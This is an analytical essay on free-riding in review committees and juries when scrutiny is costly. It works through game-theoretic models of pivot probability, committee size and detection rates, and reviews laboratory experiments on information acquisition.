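Seven people can divide these roles among themselves in 210 ways, and they disagree about which is best because a fixed voter ends up 8 points ahead of a checker. If Farid wrongly thinks he is supposed to approve, the committee's accuracy falls from 78.4% to 65.8%. Ana's vote then matters only when Ben and Carla both reject, and in that case she should reject too, whatever her own check shows. The same is true for Ben and Carla, so none of the three checkers has a reason to check any more. If the four non-checkers each choose a side privately, Ana also cannot distinguish them from people who guess.

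Members who work together for years might settle into roles, but strangers have little chance to. When Bhattacharya and colleagues tested their model in the laboratory, they put participants into new, anonymous groups every round, partly to prevent such coordination. Guha suggests that identical jurors may be more likely to behave alike than to split into those who pay attention and those who don't.

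Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, are less willing to set asymmetric equilibria aside and conclude that ruling them out would be ad hoc. They revisit Mukhopadhaya's argument about jury size in a model where inattentive jurors abstain. Besides the symmetric equilibrium, they find others in which some jurors never pay attention and the rest do so with some probability. None of these equilibria is better for every juror than another. Jurors excused from paying attention want only a few of the others to share the duty, because the verdict is then more accurate, while jurors with the duty want everyone to share it.

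A chair could settle the question by assigning the roles, but one with that authority could also let Dev, Elif, Farid and Grace abstain. The three checkers would then have the same reason to check, and nobody would have to reject good code on principle.

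## When does approving unread become everyone's best reply?

In the symmetric model, a member who skips the check guesses. Real reviewers who haven't read a change usually approve it, and most of the changes they see are sound. In a model with these two features, a committee of three or more can always end up approving everything unread. If checking takes little enough effort and the committee is small enough, it can also end up checking most items. Which of the two happens then depends on what members expect each other to do.

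The model works as follows:

- A share d of all items is defective.
- Scrutiny costs c and finds a defect with probability s. It never raises a false alarm, and whether one member finds a defect is independent of whether another does.
- A rejection must cite a defect, so a member who hasn't found one approves.
- Each member loses L if a defective item passes.

Scrutiny saves Ana something only if the item is defective, she finds the defect and her vote is pivotal. She should therefore scrutinise if

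d × L × s × P ≥ c,

where P is her pivot probability on defective items. If each colleague scrutinises with probability r, each rejects a defective item with probability rs, and the pivot formula becomes

P = C(2m, m) × [rs(1 − rs)]^m.

(In the symmetric model, s was the rate of checking. Here that rate is r.)

Suppose one change in twenty is defective, L is 100, and scrutiny costs 1 and finds 90% of defects. Then d × L × s is 4.5. A sole reviewer is always pivotal, so she spends 1 to save an expected 4.5 and catches 90% of defects. On a committee, scrutiny is worthwhile for Ana if her pivot probability on defective changes is at least 1/4.5, or 0.222. Nobody rejects a sound change, so her colleagues split evenly only on defective ones, and she reaches this threshold if they do so on one change in 90 overall. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that scrutiny is a waste of her time just because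 her vote almost never decides the outcome.

### Why a rejection has to cite a defect

Without the citation rule, Ana would do better to reject every item unread than to scrutinize it. If her colleagues reject only when they have found a defect, a single rejection proves that the item is defective. An even split among two or more colleagues always includes at least one rejection, so the item is defective whenever Ana's vote decides the outcome. Rejecting unread takes no effort and is right in every such case, while scrutiny lowers her payoff by 1 and misses a tenth of defects.

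This is the juror's reasoning from the pivotal vote, except that here it leads to rejection. It works even if only one person uses it. On a committee of three where Ana always rejects and Ben and Carla scrutinise everything, a change is blocked if either Ben or Carla finds a defect. The committee then catches 99% of defects and still accepts every sound change. But if Ben also starts rejecting everything, he and Ana block every change. A model without the citation rule would also have to count the loss from rejecting good work.

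The drawback of a citation rule is that unread votes no longer cancel out. In the symmetric model, three checkers could decide for a committee of 101 because 49 members who always rejected cancelled out 49 who always approved. Under a citation rule, nobody can cast those 49 automatic rejections, so every unread vote is an approval.

The rule also needs citations that other people can verify, since a lazy member could invent a defect. *CountChain* (Nassirzadeh, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) describes a strict version of such a rule in a computer network that counts events such as views of an online advertisement. When one participant claims that an event happened, the others see only a hash of its identifier, a kind of fingerprint from which it is hard to work out the original. Randomly chosen verifiers search their own records for an identifier that produces the same hash, and anyone who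 votes "True" must submit it, so nobody can vote "True" blindly. A "False" vote requires no proof, and the system treats a missed deadline as a "False" vote.

CountChain requires evidence for a vote to accept, so voting to reject takes no effort. In the defect model, voting to approve takes no effort because only a vote to reject requires evidence.

### Why universal approval is always an equilibrium

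The equilibrium in which nobody checks, as in the three-reviewer example, also exists on every larger committee. If all of Ana's colleagues approve everything unread, they never split evenly, so P is 0 and she gains nothing from scrutiny to offset c. This holds however large L is, because no member can prevent the loss from a defect by changing only their own vote.

Part of this result doesn't depend on the cost of scrutiny. Kirneva and Nuñez point out in *Designing binary social decisions* that under majority rule, any sufficiently lopsided set of votes is an equilibrium whatever the voters want, because no single vote can change the result. But if scrutiny were free, Ana would lose nothing by doing it, and universal approval might not last. Any positive cost makes the equilibrium strict, meaning that a member who departs from it alone ends up worse off.

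A few conscientious members can't break the pattern either. On a committee of seven, it takes four rejections to block a change. If two of Ana's colleagues scrutinise everything and four approve unread, they cast at most two rejections, so hers can't be the fourth and her check is still worth nothing. If three colleagues scrutinise everything and three approve unread, her check is worth 4.5 × 0.9³, or 3.28.

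### How scrutiny can sustain itself

On the same committee of seven, suppose Ana's six colleagues all scrutinise at the same rate. If the rate is 20%, a check is worth 0.29 to Ana, so she should rubber-stamp. At 50% it is worth 1.36, and she should scrutinise. At 90% it is worth only 0.33, because her colleagues will usually catch the defect without her. Her check is worth most when about half of her colleagues would reject a defective change.

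Economists call this structure a threshold public-good game. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyses groups in which each person decides whether to make a fixed contribution, and everyone benefits if enough people contribute. Blocking a defective change is a benefit of this kind. If scrutiny never missed a defect, the two games would be the same, with scrutiny as the contribution and a majority as the number of contributors required. But scrutiny can miss a defect, so someone may contribute and achieve nothing.

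Nöldeke and Peña (2020) describe the symmetric equilibria of the version without refunds in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*. When more than one contributor is needed, but not the whole group, the pivot probability is zero if nobody contributes. As the contribution rate increases, the probability rises to a single peak and then falls. If the cost of contributing is below the expected benefit of a contribution at the peak, the cost and the expected benefit are equal at two contribution rates, one on each side of the peak. Both rates are equilibria, and so is contributing nothing.

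The lower of these two rates is unstable. If members scrutinise slightly less often than this, a check isn't worth the effort, so they cut back further until nobody scrutinises. If they scrutinise slightly more often, a check is worth more than the effort, and the rate climbs to the higher one. The higher rate is stable because any further scrutiny wouldn't be worth the effort. Peña (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, ties the number and stability of such equilibria to the points at which the gain from changing one's choice switches sign. Here the gain from starting to scrutinise is negative below the lower rate, positive between the two rates and negative above the higher one.

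The lower rate is therefore a tipping point. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* describes it as the boundary between two basins of attraction, the ranges of starting behaviour that lead a population towards one outcome or the other. If a single contribution is enough, as under a veto rule, there is no boundary, and contributing nothing isn't an equilibrium.

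For a committee of seven, the two rates come from 20 × [rs(1 − rs)]³ = 0.222. Dividing by 20 and taking the cube root gives rs(1 − rs) = 0.223, so rs is either 0.336 or 0.664. Since s is 0.9, r is either 37% or 74%. At the higher rate, each member rejects a defective change with probability 0.664, which gives a detection rate of 82%. The table repeats the calculation for other committee sizes. These results come from the model and its assumed values, not from measurements of real committees.

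| Committee size n | Tipping point | Stable rate of scrutiny | Detection rate at the stable rate | Detection rate if everyone always scrutinised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 14% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| 5 | 29% | 82% | 89% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 37% | 74% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 43% | 68% | 76% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 48% | 63% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 13 | 53% | 58% | 57% | 99.99% |
| 15 or more | none | 0% | 0% | above 99.99% |

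On a committee of three, scrutiny collapses only if members' rate of checking falls from 97% to below 14%. On a committee of thirteen, a drop of about five percentage points is enough, which could happen in a busy month. On a committee of fifteen, a check is worth at most 0.94 even when colleagues scrutinise at the ideal rate, so if all members follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is for everyone to approve unread.

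Starting expectations can also decide the outcome. If each member of a new committee of eleven expects colleagues to scrutinise half of all changes, a check is worth slightly more than 1, and scrutiny rises towards 63%. On a committee of thirteen, the same expectation makes a check worth 0.96, and scrutiny collapses.

The square-root rule gives a quick estimate of the largest committee that can sustain scrutiny when everyone follows the same rule. A member's pivot probability peaks at about √(2/(π(n − 1))), provided that scrutiny finds at least half of defects. A check can therefore be worth its cost only if n is no larger than about

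1 + (2/π) × (dLs/c)².

With the values in the example this is 13.9, which agrees with the table. Because the ratio of benefit to cost is squared, halving the cost of scrutiny to 0.5 raises the limit from 13 members to 51, and doubling it to 2 lowers the limit to 3. The limit also falls when a smaller share of items is defective. If one change in fifty is defective instead of one in twenty, a sole reviewer should still scrutinise, since a check is worth 1.8 to her and the cost is 1, but a committee of three can't sustain scrutiny unless its members take different roles.

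The limit exists partly because a majority grows with the committee. Nöldeke and Peña instead hold the required number of contributors fixed. If six are needed and contributing costs a fifth of the benefit, contributions can continue in groups of up to 22. If the cost is low enough, they can continue in groups of any size. Palfrey and Rosenthal also considered a requirement that grows in proportion to the group and, according to Nöldeke and Peña, argued that the only equilibria that then survive in groups of every size are those in which each person either always or never contributes.

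### Dividing the work on larger committees

A committee of fifteen can still catch defects if its members take different roles. Suppose that nine always scrutinise and six always approve unread. A check is worth 1.72 to each of the nine, so they should continue. A tenth scrutiniser would gain only 0.77, so the other six should continue too. This is an equilibrium, and the committee catches about 77% of defects. (On a committee of three, dividing the work does less well. Two members scrutinise, both have to find the defect, and the committee catches 81% instead of 96%.)

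In Palfrey and Rosenthal's game, it is an equilibrium for exactly as many people to contribute as the good requires. Each contribution is then decisive, whatever the size of the group. When each contributor succeeds only 90% of the time, this stops working in large groups, because a given person's colleagues are unlikely to produce exactly the number of rejections that would make that person's vote decisive.

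The largest committee on which scrutiny can be worth a cost of 1 has 65 members. If 36 of them scrutinise and the other 29 approve unread, each check is worth 1.01. On committees of 67 or more, Ana's check is worth less than its cost whatever her colleagues do. Her pivot probability is linear in each colleague's rate of scrutiny, so it is highest when every colleague either always or never scrutinises. We therefore only need to find the number of scrutinising colleagues that maximises it. With that number, her check is worth 0.99 on a committee of 67, and this maximum never increases as the committee grows.

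### Three meanings of "dominate"

People who say that unread approval "dominates" on a large committee may mean different things, and each requires different evidence.

In the strongest case, rubber-stamping is strictly dominant, meaning that it leaves a reviewer better off whatever the others do. This is clearest when the cost of reviewing exceeds d × L × s, which is 4.5 in the example. Even a sole reviewer, whose vote always decides, would then approve unread. Telling Ana that her colleagues scrutinise wouldn't change her choice, and neither would shrinking the committee. In the example, rubber-stamping is also strictly dominant at a cost of only 1 if the committee has at least 67 members, but in that case a smaller committee would help.

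A weaker claim is that rubber-stamping is Ana's best reply to what she expects the others to do. On a committee of seven, this is true if she expects a scrutiny rate of 20%, because her colleagues would outvote her, and if she expects 90%, because they don't need her. It is false if she expects 50%. Two members who face the same effort and stakes can therefore sensibly make different choices if they expect different scrutiny rates.

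Universal approval can also persist as a convention, in which everyone approves unread because they expect the others to, and the votes keep confirming that expectation. A committee of seven in this position would do better if all its members scrutinised at the stable rate of 74%, but no member can bring that about alone. At that rate, each member would lose about 1.6 units per change on average, including the cost of scrutiny, compared with 5 under universal approval.

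The usual free-riding argument takes the other members' behaviour as given and shows that approving unread is a best reply when the chance of casting the deciding vote is low enough. If members approve by default, the argument also shows that a convention of unread approval can last. It doesn't show that a committee must end up with that convention or, without further facts about costs and stakes, that approving unread is strictly dominant.

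In practice these situations can look identical, since the voting record contains only approvals. The sole-reviewer test that separates free-riders from partisans also helps here. If a member starts reading once she decides alone, she was approving unread in response to the committee she was on. She might read on that committee too if she had good reason to expect enough scrutiny from her colleagues.

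### When rejection is the easier vote

A low pivot probability makes Ana's choice depend less on its effect on the committee's decision and more on the personal downsides of each option. In the defect model, this favours approval because the only personal downside is the effort of scrutiny, which approving unread avoids. If approving were risky for her personally, she might reject instead.

*Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2014) studies this case. Its main example is the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose members vote on whether new drugs should be approved. After Posicor, a drug for high blood pressure, caused more than 140 deaths, newspapers scrutinized only the committee members who had voted for it, even though the committee as a whole had made the mistake.

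In the model, every member gains W if the committee approves a good drug and loses C if it approves a bad one. Members who voted for the bad drug lose a further K in reputation. If the committee rejects a drug, everyone gets zero, and nobody finds out whether the drug was good. Members receive their evidence free of charge, so they have no scrutiny to skip. A member should vote to approve only if

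W × (chance of being pivotal on a good drug) − C × (chance of being pivotal on a bad drug) ≥ K × (chance that the committee approves a bad drug).

Only the left side depends on being pivotal. Suppose, for illustration, that approving a good drug is worth 100 to each member, that being blamed for a bad one is a loss of 10, and that a drug the committee is about to approve has a 2% chance of being bad. Ana's expected loss from blame if she votes for it is then 0.2. If her pivot probability is below 0.002, her expected gain from influencing the result is smaller than that. On a committee of nine whose other members each approve independently with probability 0.95, her pivot probability is only 0.0004, so she should vote against a drug she believes is safe and hope that the others approve it.

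The equilibria are then the reverse of those in the defect model. Universal rejection is always an equilibrium, but universal approval can be one only if approval requires unanimity, because otherwise any member could switch to rejection and avoid the risk of blame without changing the result. Midjord and colleagues describe voting to approve a good drug as a public good, since everyone benefits if the drug is approved but only those who vote for it risk their reputations.

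How far a large committee moves towards rejection depends on whether the experts' errors are independent. If they are, a large committee that follows its evidence almost never approves a bad drug. The risk of blame then shrinks as fast as the pivot probability, and members keep voting on their evidence as long as K isn't too large. But experts rely on the same clinical trials, which can mislead all of them. Midjord and colleagues show that if there is any chance of such a shared error, the risk of blame doesn't shrink to zero, and a large enough committee rejects almost everything, however small K is.

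Pooling evidence before the vote doesn't solve the problem, because each member would still prefer the others to cast the approving votes. Spreading the blame over more people doesn't solve it either if each person's share falls more slowly than 1/√n. The final version of the paper, *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs* (2017), adds blame for voting against a drug that turns out to be beneficial, and again finds that the predictions depend on how the experts' information arises.

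Evidence from real committees is suggestive but not strong. In an earlier version of the paper, Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2013) examined votes from 174 meetings of 21 FDA committees, with between 3 and 26 members voting. With each additional member, the likelihood that a given member voted for approval fell by 1.3 percent, or about 30 percent between the smallest and largest committees. However, committee sizes varied partly because the FDA invited outside experts on particular drugs. If it invited more experts for harder cases, larger committees would approve less often even if nobody worried about blame. The model's prediction is also clear only for very large committees. In smaller ones, an extra member can make approval more likely because the committee has more evidence.

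Blame has a different effect when a rejection must cite a defect. If everyone else on the committee approves unread, Ana still can't stop a defective change. But if each person who approved it loses K when it fails, she can escape that loss by scrutinising the change, finding the defect and voting against it. This saves her d × s × K on average, which exceeds the effort of scrutiny, set at 1, if K is more than about 22, or less than a quarter of what she loses from the defect. Universal unread approval is then no longer an equilibrium. If half of all defects never come to light, K has to be about 44. The incentive also weakens as her colleagues start to scrutinise, because fewer defective changes pass and there is less blame to avoid. If rejections didn't have to cite a defect, Ana could escape the blame with less effort by rejecting every change unread.

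## Does a larger committee make worse decisions once scrutiny is costly?

A larger committee can make worse decisions, but it doesn't have to. Each member has less reason to check, but more people might check, so the committee's total information can rise or fall. Both happen in the symmetric model when, as before, a check costs 5 points and is right 70% of the time.

| Committee size n | Chance that a member checks | Average number of checks | Committee is right |
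|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3 | 78.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 83.7% |
| 7 | 67% | 4.7 | 77.3% |
| 9 | 37% | 3.3 | 67.8% |
| 11 | 0% | 0 | 50% |

The committee of nine makes more checks on average than the committee of three but reaches worse decisions, because the five or six members who don't check guess instead and can outvote those who did. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about large committees, mainly because they make different assumptions about how members combine what they know and how much effort it takes to get the first piece of information.

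### Juries of six and twelve

In Mukhopadhaya's model, inattentive jurors do no such damage, because they vote with the majority of the attentive ones. A correct verdict is worth 1 to each juror, and being attentive reduces a juror's payoff by 0.1. Bag and colleagues restate the model's equations. Solving them for two of the accuracy levels Mukhopadhaya used gives the following chances of a correct verdict.

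| Jury size | Attentive jurors are right 70% of the time | Attentive jurors are right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 94.3% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 91.6% |
| 12 | 68.1% | 89.9% |

On these numbers the American judges were wrong to prefer twelve jurors to six, though the difference is only one or two percentage points. Both juries have about 2.3 attentive jurors on average, but the number varies more on the larger jury. With 95% accuracy, the chance that nobody is listening rises from 5.5% with six jurors to 7.3% with twelve. The first attentive juror adds much more than the fifth, so a jury that varies between none and five does worse than one that reliably has two or three.

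Mukhopadhaya treats a verdict as worthless if no juror paid attention, although a coin toss would be right half the time. When Bag and colleagues assume a coin toss instead, jurors pay attention less often, because the outcome when nobody does is less bad. If attentive jurors are right 75% of the time, accuracy then falls from 75% with one juror to 71% with three and 69% with twelve. The decline depends on all jurors following the same rule. If three jurors sometimes pay attention and the rest never do, adding more inattentive jurors doesn't change the accuracy.

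Bag and colleagues also subtract the jurors' costs from the value of the verdict, and find that a single judge does best. But they add up the costs of everyone on the jury while counting the value of a correct verdict only once, as if it benefited one person. When a decision affects thousands of people, such as the users of a program, accuracy should count for far more.

### Why an oversized committee may lose little

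Koriyama and Szentes model a group of N people who all want a yes-or-no decision to be right, and they count the benefit to the whole group. A committee of k of these people makes the decision. Each member can buy one piece of evidence, called a signal, at cost c. The members then pool their signals and choose whatever the combined evidence favours, so the only strategic choice is whether to buy.

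Let g(n) be the value to each person of one more signal when the committee already has n. This value falls as n rises. When a member's k − 1 colleagues all buy a signal, she should buy one too if g(k − 1) exceeds its cost, c. Let K be the size of the largest committee for which this holds. In committees of up to K members, the only equilibrium is for every member to buy, and each additional member raises social welfare, the total benefit to all N people minus the cost of the signals.

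Committees larger than K have many equilibria. In each, some members may acquire a signal for certain, others may acquire one with some probability, and the rest never do. For a given number of members who acquire a signal for certain, welfare falls as more of the others randomise. Koriyama and Szentes deduce that the best size, k*, is either K or K + 1. The best committee stays small even in an enormous population because each member weighs the cost of a signal only against her own benefit.

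Their main theorem is that in any committee larger than k*, even the worst equilibrium gives higher welfare than a committee of k* − 2 members who all buy. This is because members who randomise must be indifferent between buying and not buying, so one more signal must be worth exactly c to them on average. If the committee often ended up with very few signals, another one would be worth more than c, and members would buy more often.

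In the numerical example, the population is 100, a signal costs 0.0001, and the two possible errors cause each person losses of 0.7 and 0.3 on the same scale. K is 11 and k* is 12. A committee of ten, all of whom buy a signal, decides wrongly in 0.078% of cases. If all 100 people sit on the committee and randomise, each buys a signal with a probability of about 14%, but the committee decides wrongly in 0.053% of cases. The total loss to the population, including the cost of signals, is about 0.034 with ten members and 0.024 with a hundred. With no information, the loss would be 21.

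However, the theorem guarantees only that a large committee does better than a committee of k* − 2 members. If a second signal isn't worth buying, k* is at most 2, so the guarantee is only that a large committee does better than one with no information.

It also depends on two conditions. First, the committee must use all the information its members acquire. A show of hands doesn't do this, because a member who is certain counts the same as one who is barely leaning. Second, g(n + 1)/g(n) must rise with n, so that the value of further signals falls by the largest proportions first. Normally distributed signals meet this condition if the two options look equally good beforehand.

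Koriyama and Szentes prove that binary signals, which point to one answer or the other, violate the second condition. If each check is right 70% of the time, one check gives 70% accuracy. A second leaves accuracy at 70% because it can at most produce a tie, so it is pointless even if it takes no effort. Three checks give 78.4%, four give the same, and five give 83.7%. Starting from a 50% guess, successive checks therefore add 20, 0, 8.4, 0 and 5.3 percentage points, so their value doesn't fall steadily.

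Pooling findings can, on its own, help a committee catch many more defects. In the defect model, a committee of fifteen whose members all follow the same rule approves everything unread. If its members compared notes and a single confirmed defect were enough to stop a change, each would scrutinise about 11% of changes and the committee would catch about 80% of defects. It would still catch more than 77% however large it became, compared with 90% for a sole reviewer.

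### When the first bit of information is almost free

In these models a member either acquires a whole signal or learns nothing. In Martinelli's model, voters choose how much to learn. A voter with information of quality x is right with probability 1/2 + x and bears a cost C(x), which rises faster as x grows. She keeps learning until the marginal cost, C′(x), equals her pivot probability times the value to her of a correct result. In a large electorate that product is tiny, so x must be tiny too.

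The majority can still do well if each voter's advantage over a coin toss, x, doesn't shrink too fast as the committee grows. With n voters and a small x, the expected lead of the right answer is proportional to n × x, while random variation in the vote is proportional to √n, so the majority's accuracy depends on x√n.

If information of quality x costs a voter x² and a correct result is worth 1, the marginal cost is 2x. In a committee of n, a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so x is too, and x√n approaches a constant as n grows. Martinelli calculates that committees of 101 and 1,001 voters both choose wrongly about 26% of the time, and that an infinitely large electorate would do no better.

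If information costs x³, its marginal cost falls faster than x does, so x shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. With 101 voters, each is right 58.2% of the time and the majority is wrong 4.7% of the time. With 1,001 voters, each is right only 53.2% of the time, but the majority is wrong 2.0% of the time, and its error rate approaches zero as the electorate grows. But if the marginal cost is positive even at x = 0, voters in a large enough electorate learn nothing, and the majority is as likely to be wrong as right.

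Large electorates that do well by this standard may still do worse than one person. In both examples, a single voter who decided the outcome alone would acquire perfect information, and accuracy drops when the electorate grows from one voter to three.

In Chen's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* (2021), members choose how much to learn, then report numbers that the committee averages, instead of voting yes or no. The value of a little more information then depends only on the committee's total. If each additional unit costs a member more than the last, a larger committee spreads the work and collects more in total, although each member learns less. If every unit costs the same, the total doesn't change with size, and a hundred members each collect a hundredth of what one member would alone. If even the first unit has a positive marginal cost, the total stays below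 a fixed limit, and so does the committee's accuracy.

In one of Chen's examples, small committees do worse than larger ones. Before anyone gathers evidence, one answer has a 90% chance of being right, much as most software changes are sound. Committees of up to eight members learn nothing, because a little evidence wouldn't change their minds and gathering a lot would be too much work for so few people. With nine members, gathering evidence becomes worthwhile, and each member learns more as the committee grows to about thirteen.

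With yes-or-no reports, Chen finds that accuracy approaches 100% whenever the first unit of precision has zero marginal cost. This seems more optimistic than Martinelli's result, since accuracy in his x² example stays at 74% even though marginal cost also starts at zero. Chen attributes the difference to Martinelli's coarser signals, but the two models also measure information in different units. Chen's members choose how much precision to acquire, and a small amount improves a vote roughly in proportion to its square root. A constant marginal cost of precision is therefore much like Martinelli's x² cost, and in that case accuracy in Chen's model also stays below 100%.

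A more serious problem with applying Martinelli's optimistic result to verification is that his main model assumes voters are indifferent between the options before they learn anything. Heese's *On Political Information and Culture* drops this assumption and finds a second equilibrium, in which the initial favourite almost always wins in a large electorate, whether or not it is the better option. This happens even when acquiring the first bit of information takes almost no effort. The reason is much the same as for unread approval in the defect model. Voters who learn nothing back the favourite, so if most of the others know little, a voter who learns the truth can rarely change the outcome.

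### When opening the file takes an hour

A fixed cost changes the x² example completely. Suppose a correct decision is worth 100 points and information costs 100x², as before, but a member must also pay F points to open the file. If she opens it, she learns until 200x = 100P, where P is her pivot probability, so x = P/2. This improves her expected result by 50P² points and costs 25P² on top of the fixed cost. Opening the file is therefore worth it only if

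25P² ≥ F.

When F is 0, members learn something however large the committee is. When F is 1, a hundredth of what a correct decision is worth, a member opens the file only if P is at least 0.2. If members who don't open the file guess, and everyone follows the same rule, nobody on a committee of more than 15 opens it. Reducing F to a quarter of a point raises the limit to 63 members, but any positive F sets some limit. Koriyama and Szentes conjecture that oversized committees lose only a little when information has both fixed and variable costs, but they don't prove it, and the committee in their model pools its information.

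Members may also differ in how much effort checking takes them. Martinelli (2007), in *Rational ignorance and voting behavior*, finds that the share of voters who become informed falls to zero as the electorate grows. In at least one equilibrium, some voters still become informed if the effort required ranges all the way down to zero. Koriyama and Szentes report Martinelli's finding that if everyone's effort exceeds some positive minimum, nobody in a large electorate becomes informed in any equilibrium. (This must refer to equilibria in which members follow the same rule, because in the earlier example three checkers decide for a committee of 101.) Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, describe a similar pattern for voting itself. In the standard model, only people who can vote at no cost still do so as the population grows.

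For example, suppose each member's checking cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10 points, a check is right 70% of the time, and members who don't check guess. About 14 members of a 101-member committee then check, compared with about 43 on a 1,001-member committee. The share of checkers falls from 14% to 4%, but both committees are right about 71% of the time. If everyone's cost were 2 points higher, nobody on either committee would check, because a check is never worth more than 1.6 points, even on the smaller committee. *Rational ignorance and voting behavior* therefore predicts a small, well-informed minority, while Martinelli's earlier model predicts that everyone knows a little.

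The pessimistic results are the best fit for a yes-or-no committee whose members each need an hour to open the file. Members can't get a first bit of information with almost no effort, and they don't pool what they find because they vote without discussion. If they also all follow the same rule, larger committees eventually do worse. In the defect model, for example, the detection rate peaks with three members.

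Some real committees come closer to the optimistic assumptions. A reviewer who wrote the neighbouring code last week may need only a minute to check a change, much like Martinelli's voters, who can become informed with almost no effort. But Martinelli's voters can tip the result because uninformed votes roughly cancel out, whereas unread approvals all count in favour of the change. Members can also skim the description of a change with almost no effort, but their errors aren't independent because they all read the same description. Discussing findings before the vote would bring a committee closer to Koriyama and Szentes's model, provided that members who haven't read the change reject it when a colleague shows them a defect.

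## Do people in experiments free-ride as the theory predicts?

People in laboratory experiments do free-ride, but the size of the group affects them much less than the theory predicts. When checks are noisy, many members of large groups buy checks that aren't worth the price to them, and many members of small groups don't buy checks that would be worth it. People follow the predictions most closely when checks are perfect.

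### Guessing the colour of a jar

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested their model on 368 students at the University of Pittsburgh, in 32 sessions of 25 rounds. In each round a computer sorted the participants into new groups of 3, 7 or 13 and gave each group a red or a blue jar, without revealing which. The red jar held seven red balls and three blue ones, and the blue jar held the reverse. Each member could pay to see one ball, a check with 70% accuracy. Everyone then had to vote, as in the model, and each member earned 100 points, worth one dollar, if the majority was right. In some sessions all ten balls had the jar's colour, so a check was always right.

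The predictions in the table are for the symmetric equilibrium.

| Group size | Accuracy of a check | Cost in points | Members who buy: predicted | Members who buy: observed | Group is right: predicted | Group is right: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 5 | 100% | 69.5% | 78.4% | 68.5% |
| 7 | 70% | 5 | 66.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 81.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 8 | 100% | 58.2% | 78.4% | 64.5% |
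| 7 | 70% | 8 | 0% | 51.4% | 50% | 71.0% |
| 13 | 70% | 8 | 0% | 46.3% | 50% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 70% | 25 | 0% | 27.2% | 50% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 8 | 82.5% | 81.5% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| 7 | 100% | 8 | 44.7% | 55.6% | 90.2% | 95.0% |

When noisy checks cost 8 points, the theory predicted that everyone in groups of three would buy one and that no one in groups of seven or thirteen would. Purchases actually fell gradually, from 58% to 51% to 46%. This decline isn't statistically significant when comparing session averages, but there were only four sessions for each row of the table, and their averages varied a lot (from 34% to 75% in groups of seven). A regression on all 9,200 individual decisions did find that people in larger groups bought significantly less often.

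Group accuracy rose significantly, from 64.5% in groups of three to 76% in groups of thirteen, although the theory predicted a fall. After the cost of checks, members of the largest groups averaged about 72 points a round, compared with 50 if they had all followed the theory. Members of groups of three averaged about 60 but could have earned 70.

With perfect checks, purchases fell from 82% in groups of three to 56% in groups of seven, and accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, much as the theory predicts. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that free-riding is easier to understand when checks are perfect. They also point out that the predicted purchase rates are far from both 0% and 100%. Mistakes around a prediction of 45% can partly cancel out, whereas every mistake raises purchases when the prediction is 0%.

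### Why members of large groups kept buying

The mistakes cost little. If everyone bought at the average rate observed, a noisy check was worth about 9.5 points to a member of a group of three, 5.5 points in a group of seven and 3.7 points in a group of thirteen. At a price of 8 points, a member of the largest groups who bought a check lost about 4 cents. Doing this in all 25 rounds cost about a dollar, compared with average earnings of about $24. In groups of three, a member who didn't buy lost about 1.5 cents a round.

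One possible explanation is that participants ignored the rest of the group and acted as if they were deciding alone. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Duffy and Tavits in which many voters greatly overestimated their chance of casting the deciding vote. Someone who thinks her vote always decides should pay up to 20 points for a noisy check, and 28% of the participants in groups of thirteen bought one in every round. The sessions with a cost of 25 tested this explanation, because even a person deciding alone should refuse at that price. Purchases dropped to 27% but not to zero, so people responded to the price, though less than the explanation predicts. It also fails to explain the results in groups of three, where people who ignored the others would have bought every time at a cost of 5 or 8.

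Participants might also have settled into roles, with some checking and others guessing. If so, they should have bought information less often after rounds in which many of the others had bought it. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested for this in three treatments. The estimated effect was in the predicted direction in all three, but it was significant in only one.

They favour a third explanation, noisy best replies combined with risk aversion. In a model of noisy best replies, people usually choose the better option when the difference is large, but choose almost at random when it is small. If G is the average gain from buying a check, a member buys with probability

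1/(1 + e^(−λG)),

where λ measures how sensitive people are to gains. When λ is zero they toss a coin, and as λ grows they approach the perfect best replies of the theory. Members also expect the others to make mistakes. This model accounts for too few purchases in small groups and too many in large ones, since noise pulls both towards 50%.

Risk aversion can raise or lower purchases, because buying a check makes a correct decision more likely, but someone who doesn't buy one keeps the money even if the group is wrong. Adding risk aversion reduces the model's mean squared error by about 15%. With one set of values for all six treatments with noisy checks, the combined model predicts purchase rates of 54%, 46% and 43% for groups of 3, 7 and 13 at a cost of 8, close to the observed rates. It fits poorly for groups of 7 at a cost of 5, where it predicts 52% but the students bought checks 77%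 of the time.

The noise is more plausible than the risk aversion. The fitted level of risk aversion looks moderate within a one-dollar game, but someone that risk-averse in ordinary life would refuse to stake 64 cents on a fair coin toss, however large the prize. The estimate probably reflects something else about how the students decided.

### When members can abstain

In Pittsburgh, members who hadn't bought a check had to guess. Großer and Seebauer compared compulsory and voluntary voting in an experiment with 220 students at the University of Cologne. Each participant was always in groups of three or always in groups of seven, and played 30 rounds in which everyone had to vote and 30 in which members could abstain. A check cost 25 points and was right 75% of the time, and a correct group decision earned each member 200 points. With 800 points worth one euro, the stakes were even smaller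 than in Pittsburgh.

In theory, a member who hasn't checked should abstain if she can, which makes the first check more valuable. If everyone else abstains, the only checker decides the outcome, and her check is worth 50 points, twice its cost. If everyone else has to guess, her check is worth only 25 points in a group of three and about 16 in a group of seven.

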